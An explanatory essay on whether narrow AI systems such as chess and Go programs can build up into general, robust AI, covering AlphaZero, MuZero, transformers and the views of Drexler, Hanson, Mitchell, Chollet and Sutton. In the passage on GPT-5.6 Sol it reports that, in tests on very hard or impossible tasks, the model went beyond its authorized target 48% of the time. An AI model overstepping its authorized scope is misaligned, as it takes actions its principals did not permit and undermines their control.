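# Can narrow AI systems bootstrap into general and robust ones without massive human input?

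## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence (AI), bootstrapping is a process in which a system's present abilities produce its next ones, with little added from outside. The question is a forecasting one about whether progress on narrow applications, such as playing games or predicting the shapes of proteins, can build up in this way into AI that combines its skills freely and keeps working in new conditions, without people engineering each step. Those who expect this often picture an evolutionary chain of AI systems, each useful in its own niche and each inheriting something from the last.

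Two programs from 2026 give an idea of how far such a chain would have to go. Stockfish is a free program, maintained by volunteers, that does nothing but chess. According to the January 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18, it beats any human even on old hardware, and on the best hardware it searches more than 500 million positions a second. Version 19 prints an error message and shuts down if a user sends it an invalid board position or command.

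GPT-6 Astra is a language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by operating software as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows it working on a US tax form, a circuit board, a video game, the formatting of a legal document and an apartment search, all without being rebuilt between jobs. It can also play games designed for humans. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing the puzzle game cost $571. The dispute is over whether programs like Stockfish lead towards agents like Astra, and how much people have to do along the way.

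### Narrow, general, compositional, robust

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general system handles many kinds of task, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. One practical sign of narrowness, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), is that somebody usually has to reprogram the system when the context or specification changes slightly. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was narrow in this sense. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also classes its successor AlphaZero as narrow, even though it plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), because it learned by practising each game and not by generalising.

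The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's terms, describes how Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into narrow and general in 2023. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead proposed five levels of generality, the highest being an agent that can do every kind of human cognitive task. A graded scale suits this question better because a chain of systems might become somewhat more general and then stall, which a two-way split would hide.

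A system can also be compositional or robust, and it can have either property without the other. It is compositional if it can combine known skills or concepts in new ways to solve problems it did not meet in training. It is robust, or resilient, if it still works when conditions differ from training or when someone tries to make it fail.

Stockfish is robust but not compositional, at least outside chess. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) worried that a chess program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the back-rank pieces before each game, which gives 1,440 different starting positions without changing the general principles of chess. People now play a close relative of that game, called Fischer Random Chess, and Stockfish 18 improved at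 both it and ordinary chess. So the program copes with a change that would make memorised openings useless. It may well combine familiar chess ideas in positions nobody has seen before, but it has no other skill to combine with chess.

The reverse case is GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced. Sol could combine its skills but did not reliably stay within its instructions. It scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that requires reading a screen, planning and operating programs together, and spent roughly 75 minutes on each task. OpenAI also tested how its models behave when a task is very hard or impossible. In that test, without the safeguards of the public product, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. Astra did so 0% of the time, so this weakness was not permanent.

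Robustness is also easy to confuse with generality. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes a distinction between adapting to "known unknowns" within a single task and adapting to "unknown unknowns" across a broad category of related tasks. A shuffled back rank is a known unknown because Stockfish's developers could anticipate it.

### How a system gets its abilities

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training a model, usually on a very large body of human-made text and images. The model learns to fill in the missing parts of incomplete examples. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 Stanford University report, gives the example "I really enjoyed reading your", where "book" is a better guess for the next word than "coffee". Nobody has to label the examples, because the rest of the text contains the answer. The hope for generality depends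 on transfer, which is when training on one task improves performance on another.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using scores to make successful attempts more likely. The model makes these attempts in a training environment, a simulated or recorded task setting with a scoring rule. AlphaGo's environment was a Go board, and the only score was a win or a loss. An agent's environment might be a copy of some office software with a job to finish in it.

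In self-play, a system improves by competing with copies of itself or setting problems for them. AlphaZero learned this way, over more than five million games. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves as fast as the player, so practice stays hard enough to be useful and nobody has to find better opponents.

A verifier is an automatic check of whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. With a verifier, a model can train on enormous numbers of attempts without a person grading them. Chess and formal mathematics have exact verifiers that take little compute to run, but apartment hunting does not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it wrote the proof in a language that a proof checker can check step by step.

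Some of an agent's abilities come not from its model but from its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI updated its scaffold when it released Astra, and credits the new scaffold and model together for finishing tasks on one web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast.

### What people put in

Human input includes designing the system, providing data, creating tasks and training environments, writing scoring rules, and selecting what to keep. A system can need little of one kind of input and a massive amount of another, and people who disagree about bootstrapping are sometimes just counting different kinds.

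AlphaZero used no human game data, since it learned by playing against itself. But people designed its network and search procedure, and people chose the games. They didn't have to devise a scoring rule only because the rules of chess, shogi and Go already define who has won. A language model is close to the opposite case. It needs very little step-by-step engineering but a vast amount of human writing, though hardly any of the writers meant to train a machine. Whether that counts as "massive human input" depends on whether the person asking is worried about the amount of human material or the amount of engineering.

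One kind of human input can also shrink while similar work continues alongside it. For years Stockfish evaluated chess positions partly with formulas that its programmers wrote by hand. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped those formulas and used only neural networks for evaluation. The design work then moved to the networks. The main network was on its eighth version at the time, and Stockfish 19 uses an architecture labelled version 16, with new features for pairs of pawns. The project still asks for programmers and donated computer time.

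Scoring has been hard to automate outside games. As AI100 noted, a human programmer usually defines the reward for a single domain. Researchers have tried to avoid this with intrinsic motivation, which rewards a system for exploring something new or for making a wrong prediction and learning from it. Such a reward is supposed to be useful in any domain. Human selection leaves few traces, because developers discard the versions that did not work before they publish a system.

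### What one system can pass to the next

In a chain of AI systems, a new system can build on an old one in three ways. It can start with the old system's trained weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), which carry over its skill. It can learn from data that the old system produced. Or its makers can reuse methods that they or others learned from building the old system.

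A chess model from Princeton University inherited in all these ways. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) wanted a system that plays well and can explain its moves in English. They took a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and a small general language model with little or no chess training. In the first stage they froze both and trained only a bridge that passes the chess network's internal state to the language model. The training questions started with where each piece stands and progressed to which pieces would attack a given square several moves later. A program generated and checked every answer.

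GPT-5.6 Sol then produced the training data by writing sample explanations for 15,000 positions, and the researchers filtered out those with illegal moves or mistakes. The training method came from AlphaZero. The model looks ahead to find a better answer than it would give offhand, is trained to give that better answer straight away, and repeats the process. AlphaZero did this with numbers, while the Princeton group used paragraphs of English. Over seven rounds, the model, Queen, rose from a rating of 1782 to 2697. The median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess has a rating of 2730, and Sol's is 2071.

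Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports less flattering figures from the same research. The Leela network alone rates 2987, slightly above Queen. Without that network, the language model rates 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. So Queen's chess ability came from Leela's weights. The gain from joining the two systems is that Queen can explain chess, which the chess network could not do at all and the language model could not do with any authority. But three researchers chose the parts, designed the bridge, wrote the lessons, and tried other language models and other kinds of bridge.

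Stockfish is another descendant of Leela. The Stockfish team trains its network on hundreds of billions of positions, and a strong Leela network has rescored all of them. Leela thus supplied weights for Queen and training data for Stockfish. That makes it a stepping stone, an intermediate system or skill that makes a later one reachable, whether or not anyone intended it.

Methods seem to transfer furthest from one AI system to another. AI100 observed that the method used to produce AlphaGo was general, although the player itself was not. A Go network's weights have no obvious use for writing English, yet the training loop carried over to Queen's explanations. This transfer still depends on people, who have to understand the method, see where else it might work and adapt it. When people name AlphaGo as an ancestor of today's agents, they can point mostly to methods that researchers passed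 on in this way.

### The child machine and the ultraintelligent machine

The idea is about as old as the computer. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated the work of programming one by hand. At Turing's pace of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years, if they discarded none of their work. Turing proposed instead to program something like a child's mind, which might be simple, and then educate it.

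Turing thought no one would get the child machine right at the first try, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process with evolution: the machine's structure corresponded to the hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. The plan would reduce the design work, but people would still do the teaching and all of the selecting.

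Turing also saw a limit in teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry, so he thought the machine would need some kind of language too. Developers now pretrain models on text before using reinforcement learning, which fits that advice rather well. Some people favoured starting with chess, while others wanted to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English. Turing did not know which was right and thought both should be tried.

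Good went from people teaching machines to machines building machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is pure bootstrapping, but it can start only after people build a machine that outdoes them at every intellectual activity. Good expected them to train that machine much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement.

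For the years before that, Good imagined that people and machines would work closely together, and that by about 1980 the results would be impressive enough to attract large grants for further development. In this scenario, useful systems already lead to later ones, but they do so by attracting funding.

Later writers have given three main answers to the question. The first is that narrow systems add up to general ability when engineers join them, as in Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a growing set of services. The second is that combining narrow systems cannot produce generality, however many there are and however good each one is. The third is that an automated search can produce the whole sequence with people supplying little more than the start. Jeff Clune's version of this is AI-generating algorithms, which would learn by themselves how to produce general AI.

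## The view that narrow systems add up when engineers join them

Companies already gain a broad range of abilities by combining specialists. A chemicals firm needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, so it hires people who trained separately and know little of each other's work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become general in the same way, without any one system that can do everything. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

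### Services that build other services

Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation system takes in text, outputs a translation, and is then done. The system can still draw on broad knowledge to do this task. Drexler expected a really good translator to benefit from knowing philosophy, history and geophysics, while still only translating.

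Services can also use one another. A self-driving car needs perception, planning and guidance, and each can be a separate service that the rest of the car uses. Some services would only coordinate others.

A large collection of this kind would still fail at any job for which nobody had built a service, so Drexler adds a service that develops new ones. It would interpret a request, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, train and test the new system, and improve it after people had used it. Drexler takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the development service would have that ability even if everything it made were narrow. A slide in Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) reads: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

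This arrangement separates learning from competence. The two are easy to confuse because in humans both depend on the same brain. Drexler gives the example of a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. Most people would still call that scientist intelligent. Similarly, a finished service can be fixed software, while the learning happens in a development system that pools the experience of every copy in use.

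General ability then belongs to the collection of services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering part of it. A network could turn every request and every service into a vector, a long list of numbers, and learn to place each request near the services that can meet it. One common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions. A huge catalogue of services would not be an obstacle in itself, because Drexler noted that an existing algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

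If no narrow system covers a request, it goes to a broader, slower system, such as a program that can train a new narrow system from suitable data. If that fails, the request goes to AI research services, which might try new network designs or training methods. The user would see a single system that can do almost anything but takes longer on unusual requests.

The matching is the best-supported part of this plan. It is harder to imagine breaking a large job into the right tasks by lookup, and a coordinator that does this well for any job already seems rather general. Drexler answers that the skill of running a chemical plant overlaps only a little with knowledge of the chemistry. That is true, but the people who run chemical plants already have general intelligence.

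The model also offers a way to make systems robust. This was part of its appeal for Drexler, who called the model partly prescriptive. Developers can test a fixed component before releasing it and build independent systems to check one another. These methods catch failures that people think to look for, but superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents who found a weakness nobody had tested for.

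### Many small tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, drew a similar view of intelligence from the history of innovation. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

Hanson's evidence is about how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. The record of the best locomotives goes back to about 1800 and is fairly smooth, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total change. Citations of academic papers follow the same distribution in every field, and the most cited papers get a relatively small share. Mathematics is no lumpier by this measure, though people like to think that a few deep results account for most of its progress. People also learn mostly lots of little things at school and at work, and Hanson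 saw no good reason to expect intelligence to be different.

On this view, narrow systems add up because intelligence is largely made of them, but they do so slowly because there are so many to build. Hanson admitted that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks much too long. A single model as versatile as GPT-6 Astra is a much bigger lump than anyone would expect from the history of locomotives.

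Progress could be fast even if AI needs many tools, as Hanson argues. In a conversation with Hanson, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) suggested that a very capable AI might be complicated inside, although a fairly small set of learning algorithms or architectures had produced all the complexity. People would then have to invent the algorithms but not build the tools one at a time. Much of the disagreement about narrow systems is about whether the tools can be produced this way.

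The history recounted in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) is less orderly than the popular version of the view implies. In that version, AI evolves along a chain in which perfecting chess leads to Go, Go leads to something harder, and eventually the result is general AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a search that tried every move and looked as far ahead as it could. Researchers then turned to Go, where that kind of search did badly. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, did much better by sampling possible lines of play and leaving some moves out, but for years the best Go programs remained at the level of a strong amateur.

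The other component of AlphaGo came from video games. In 2013 a simple neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Most researchers had thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for game playing, and several students had reached the same conclusion in their master's theses. DeepMind made AlphaGo by combining that kind of learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which was still only good enough for amateur Go. The work on perfecting chess programs contributed rather little to AlphaGo.

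### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The four programs DeepMind published between 2016 and 2019 are probably the clearest example of a chain in AI. Each needed less human knowledge of the game than the one before.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began building AlphaGo by training a "policy network" to predict expert moves, using 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. They then improved the policy network through self-play and used the resulting games to train a "value network", which estimates who is winning (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). People also designed some of the networks' input features. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol by 4–1 the following March.

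*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the expert games and the hand-designed features and started with only the rules. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). People still supplied the rules, the network design and the search method. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing that matters, they could also turn each position into eight training examples.

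That trick does not work in chess, where pawns only move forward. To get a program that could learn chess and shogi as well as Go, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed it. They also allowed for draws and stopped tuning the settings separately for each game. The resulting program, AlphaZero, has one network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. A search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, its result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

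(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The last discourages very large weights, with *c* setting how strongly. Nothing in the expression refers to Go, so the method could move to other games.

AlphaZero still depended on people for several things:

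- perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games
- a way of encoding the board and the moves, including special rules such as castling
- a network design suited to a grid
- the typical number of legal moves in each game, which set how much it explored
- a maximum game length.

AlphaZero needed 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games. In matches of 100 games, it beat the 2016 version of Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

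DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. It could not simply have copied the Go network's weights into the chess network, because the two had different inputs and outputs. The Go network took 17 grids of 19 by 19 points as input, and its output covered 362 possible moves. The chess network took 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, and its output covered 4,672.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a system whose search doesn't use the rules of the game. When AlphaZero looked ahead, it used the rules to work out the next position, the legal moves and whether the game had ended. MuZero learns a model that turns the observed board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. From this state and a proposed move, the model predicts the next hidden state and any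 immediate reward. It also predicts good moves and the likely result. The hidden state only has to carry the information that helps with these predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

MuZero still received the legal moves in the current position and the winner from the real game, so it is a little too strong to say that it learned without the rules. The researchers started with AlphaZero's network design and search settings. For chess, they extended the input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, a change that only someone who knew the rules of chess would think to make.

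MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games, and its median score across the 57 was about 20 times that of human testers on a normalised scale. Looking further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

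So the later programs could master more games with less help. But DeepMind reused the earlier programs' methods, not their skills. MuZero did not start with AlphaZero's skill at chess, and a MuZero trained for one Atari game did not use what another had learned. After the original combination of search and neural networks, DeepMind made its programs more general mainly by removing specialised parts rather than by joining services together. This fits Open Philanthropy's suggestion better than Hanson's, since one learning algorithm produced several complicated players that nobody had to build by hand.

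### From translation to general models

The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, has a similar history. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, resembles Drexler's way of finding a service. For each word, the network computes a query, compares it with a key for every word in the passage, and gathers information mainly from the words whose keys match best. In "the bank of the river", for example, attention lets the network use "river" to interpret "bank".

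This operation is useful for much more than translation. In 2018 OpenAI pretrained a transformer on many books, then adapted it to answering questions and other language tasks. This was the first GPT. Its larger successors could also translate, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. Here too, researchers reused a design and trained the skills again, because OpenAI did not start from the weights of a translation system.

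The case supports the view that narrow work builds towards general AI, because work on one application produced what became the main component of general models. It fits less well with the idea that the finished product will be a collection of specialised systems. Drexler wrote in 2019 that it would be surprising if one architecture were the best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. The transformer may not be the best at all of these, but a single trained model can now do many tasks for which Drexler expected separate services.

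Such a model may still contain specialised parts. Drexler described a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The networks began with the same design and came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training. Engineers built the arrangement but did not decide which network would do what. If general models work partly like this, narrow parts can form a general system without anyone joining them by hand.

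### Who does the bootstrapping?

An obvious objection is that the engineers bootstrapped these systems. People at DeepMind, not AlphaGo itself, guessed correctly that the system could learn without human games and built AlphaGo Zero. People also noticed that a translation network could be trained on books.

Drexler accepts that people did this work but denies that they must always do it. Research and development consists of tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training methods and running tests. AI can take these over one at a time, and each task it takes over speeds up the rest. The improvement is spread across the whole research process, so no system has to rewrite itself. Human researchers already improve AI this way, with no one of them improving every part of it.

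By 2017 researchers had already automated parts of this work. Drexler lists programs that searched for better network designs, better training algorithms and the settings that control training. In a small example from the AlphaGo line, DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method that selects the next settings to try based on the results so far. AlphaZero then reused settings across all its games.

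But an automatic search can only choose among the options somebody has given it. Bayesian optimisation could find a better setting for AlphaGo Zero's search, but it could not have made the program learn the rules for itself, because that was not one of the settings. Drexler conceded this in 2019, writing that new search spaces, fundamental innovations and the definition of tasks would depend on human insight "for some time to come". AI systems now do much more of the research than they did then.

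Drexler argues that advances in AI will allow the automation of all AI research, because they will allow the automation of all human tasks and AI research consists of human tasks. The conclusion follows, but anyone who doubts that narrow systems can add up to general ability will also doubt that they can automate every human task. Drexler therefore assumes most of what he would need to show to answer that doubt.

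A more modest version of this view is more plausible. Even narrow automation lets people test more ideas, some of which will lead to tools that automate more of the work. The human contribution to each advance can then keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. Drexler expected people to move gradually from building systems to describing what they want and judging the results. This is close to the experimenter's role in Turing's plan for a child machine.

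## The view that generality does not come from adding up narrow systems

Drexler assumes that AI can take over one task after another until it can do them all. Many people reject this. Some believe that general intelligence needs an ingredient that narrow systems lack, so combining more of them won't produce it. Others believe that development happens in the opposite order, with a system becoming broad first and people specialising it afterwards.

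### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for people's tendency to assume that any impressive program brings the whole field closer to general AI. People who make this mistake treat AI research as a single line with general intelligence at the far end, so they count even a trivial improvement as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The monkey does get slightly closer to the moon, but it can't reach the moon by getting better at climbing.

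In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives later examples of narrow systems described as first steps. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 received similar praise in 2020. Mitchell thinks narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum, and that common sense is what narrow systems lack.

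The expert systems of the 1980s illustrate Mitchell's point. These programs followed rules written by human specialists, and they failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they didn't know they were using. Programmers couldn't add the missing rules because nobody could list them. Mitchell argues that common sense starts with what infants grasp about space, time, causes, objects and other people. It also includes the ability to form general concepts and to see how a new situation resembles an old one.

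Mitchell adds that people misjudge which tasks mark progress towards human intelligence because they rank tasks by how hard humans find them. Computers reached adult level at draughts long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Chess and Go may both be among the easier tasks for a machine, so going from one to the other may be less of an advance than it seems.

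Dreyfus's argument shows that success at chess is not in itself evidence that general AI is near. But it doesn't identify which advances will fail to lead to general AI. A sceptic who applied it to Mitchell's examples would have been right about Deep Blue but wrong about GPT-3, whose successors are today's general models. A better translation program in 2017 was also a step towards general AI, though hardly anyone had reason to see it as one at the time.

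### Parts that do not fit together

Peter Voss, the founder of Aigo.ai, gave more practical reasons in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science. Narrow systems use so many different designs and ways of representing data that combining them would usually be impossible. Their intelligence also lies largely in their builders, who choose the data and the design, then tune everything for one problem. Voss thought abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning from a single example couldn't simply be "bolted on" later.

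Voss also pointed to commercial pressure. A dedicated Go machine will always beat an equally powerful general system at Go, so a company with one problem to solve has little reason to build anything general. The dedicated system's advantage still holds in chess, where the Leela network on its own has a much higher rating than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Incompatibility has proved less of an obstacle. The bridge inside Queen joined two networks that nobody had designed to work together. A scaffold can be even simpler, because a language model can use a calculator or a chess engine by writing commands to it. But connecting two systems doesn't necessarily produce one that can do a third thing. Queen can explain chess, which is roughly the sum of what its parts could do.

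Jonathan Mugan's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models*, published in The Gradient, addresses this gap between connecting systems and combining what they know. Mugan begins with the Sphex wasp, which drags a stunned cricket to the edge of its nest, goes inside to check it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket away during the check, the wasp drags it back to the edge and checks the nest again. Observers have seen the wasp repeat this up to 40 times. It has a working routine but no model of why the routine works, so it cannot skip a step that has become unnecessary.

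Mugan uses "model" to mean a piece of knowledge about how the world works, such as that a roof blocks rain. Models are useful because they can be combined. Given *x* = 15 + *z* and 3*x* + 4 = *y*, a reasoner can work out that *y* = 49 + 3*z*, which can't be derived from either equation alone. Similarly, someone who understands sticks and rocks can think of tying them together to make a hammer. The world contains far too many combinations for anyone to program an answer to each, so Mugan concluded that an AI must learn the models and combine them itself.

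On this view, combining a thousand narrow applications does not produce a general system. Drexler's coordinating service would need to understand why each of the other services works, but a narrow service can perform its task without understanding why its own method works.

### Skill that somebody has bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then at Google, argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, not the skill itself. Success at a task can therefore be poor evidence of intelligence. People easily miss the difference because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it.

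A machine can play chess well without general intelligence. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess seemed to involve planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a chess champion would need all of these. Deep Blue reached that level without most of them, and Chollet thinks it taught researchers little beyond how to build programs for similar board games. General abilities can produce skill at chess, but he sees "no clear path from the specific to the general".

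One way developers can give a system skill is to build in what they already know. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program. All the intelligence belongs to the engineer, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

The other way is to supply more data. A program could play a video game using a table that lists a good action for each of an enormous number of situations. It would find the listed situation most like the present one and copy the action. With unlimited data it could play superbly, but it would have learned nothing it could use in another game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were more like this table than people realised. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice, but within days of it being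 opened to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it. It also could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes intelligence as, roughly, the range of new situations a system can handle divided by the built-in knowledge and experience it needed to do so. If one program reaches a certain chess rating after five million games and another reaches it after fifty, they are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by this measure. To stop developers from building their own intelligence into the system, Chollet wants tests that are new to both the system and its developers.

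This distinction is useful for the question of human input, since skill gained through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data often depends on people. But Chollet went too far in 2019 when he wrote that researchers learn nothing about how to achieve generality from superhuman skill at a given task. The method that trained AlphaZero later carried over to Queen's explanations.

### Breadth first

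Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also criticizes building intelligence piece by piece, but he objects to people doing the building. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually outperform other methods.

He describes the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Then progress levels off, and the knowledge may even hinder it. Eventually somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale. This happened in chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human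 vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if it will not. With a fixed amount of computing, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But massively more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and a simpler method can then use it.

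Sutton would agree with Hanson that the contents of a mind are endlessly complicated, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what to build. He argues that people will never finish putting in those contents by hand, so they should build only the methods that can discover them.

A broad system need not come before narrow ones, since a general method can produce a very narrow system, as AlphaZero showed. Breadth came from applying a general method to broad material. A network that learns to predict the next word in contracts, recipes, physics textbooks and arguments about football gets practice at a huge variety of things without anyone having to define each one as a task.

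Developers then specialise the model by giving it instructions, supplying documents for it to consult, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This reverses the order of the chain. Companies trained one model that could do some translation, coding and legal work, then made specialised products from it, rather than building a separate system for each task and joining them. Even Voss remarked that development usually goes from general designs to narrow uses.

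Queen is a good example of how much training data this order saves. Because its language model could already write English, the researchers could start teaching it to explain chess with examples from only 15,000 positions, far too few for a network that also had to learn the language. This order applies to skills more than to methods, though, since the transformer came from narrow work on translation.

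### The human writing underneath

This route requires a vast store of human writing, so Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of his own lesson. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

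He developed the point with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The internet is finite, and the world contains far more than people have written about it. Developers can generate synthetic data, but Javed argued that human experts still have to decide which data is worth generating. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what data could teach it to do this, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights might not need those experts.

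Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, replied that a model that starts with human writing will get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A system that starts with nothing, he argued, might run for a very long time without producing a single valid proof. Sutton accepted that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to those who do without it.

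His best precedent is AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo, but most work outside games is much harder to score. Developers of language models have so far followed Patel's approach, and the leading models of 2026 still begin by training on human text.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that adapting a general model also takes human work. Someone has to choose the prompts, the fine-tuning settings and the documents to retrieve, so "the human has been moved, not removed". Kriuk also claims that a frontier model in 2026 needs vastly more people to build and operate than a narrow model did in 2016, but gives no count. The claim seems plausible, though a general model also does the work of many narrow ones, so the number of people per task could have fallen.

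Kriuk's other complaint is less convincing. He says a transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would solve the problem better. But an agent that can write and run programs can build the decision tree and use it.

### The two objections after GPT-6 Astra

Some researchers think the argument about a missing ingredient is over. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that human-level machine intelligence has arrived. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) reports that the four define general intelligence as breadth and depth and do not require perfection. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* explains that they also think people should judge a machine as they judge one another, by what it says and does.

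Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks isolate narrow abilities and reveal little about how a system copes with novelty or changing goals. This is a fair warning about test scores, but it is less persuasive against an agent that can fill in a tax form and finish a video game. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* sensibly argues that a machine's abilities need not follow the human pattern, so it may fail at something obvious and still be highly intelligent in general. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of task does not prove broad ability.

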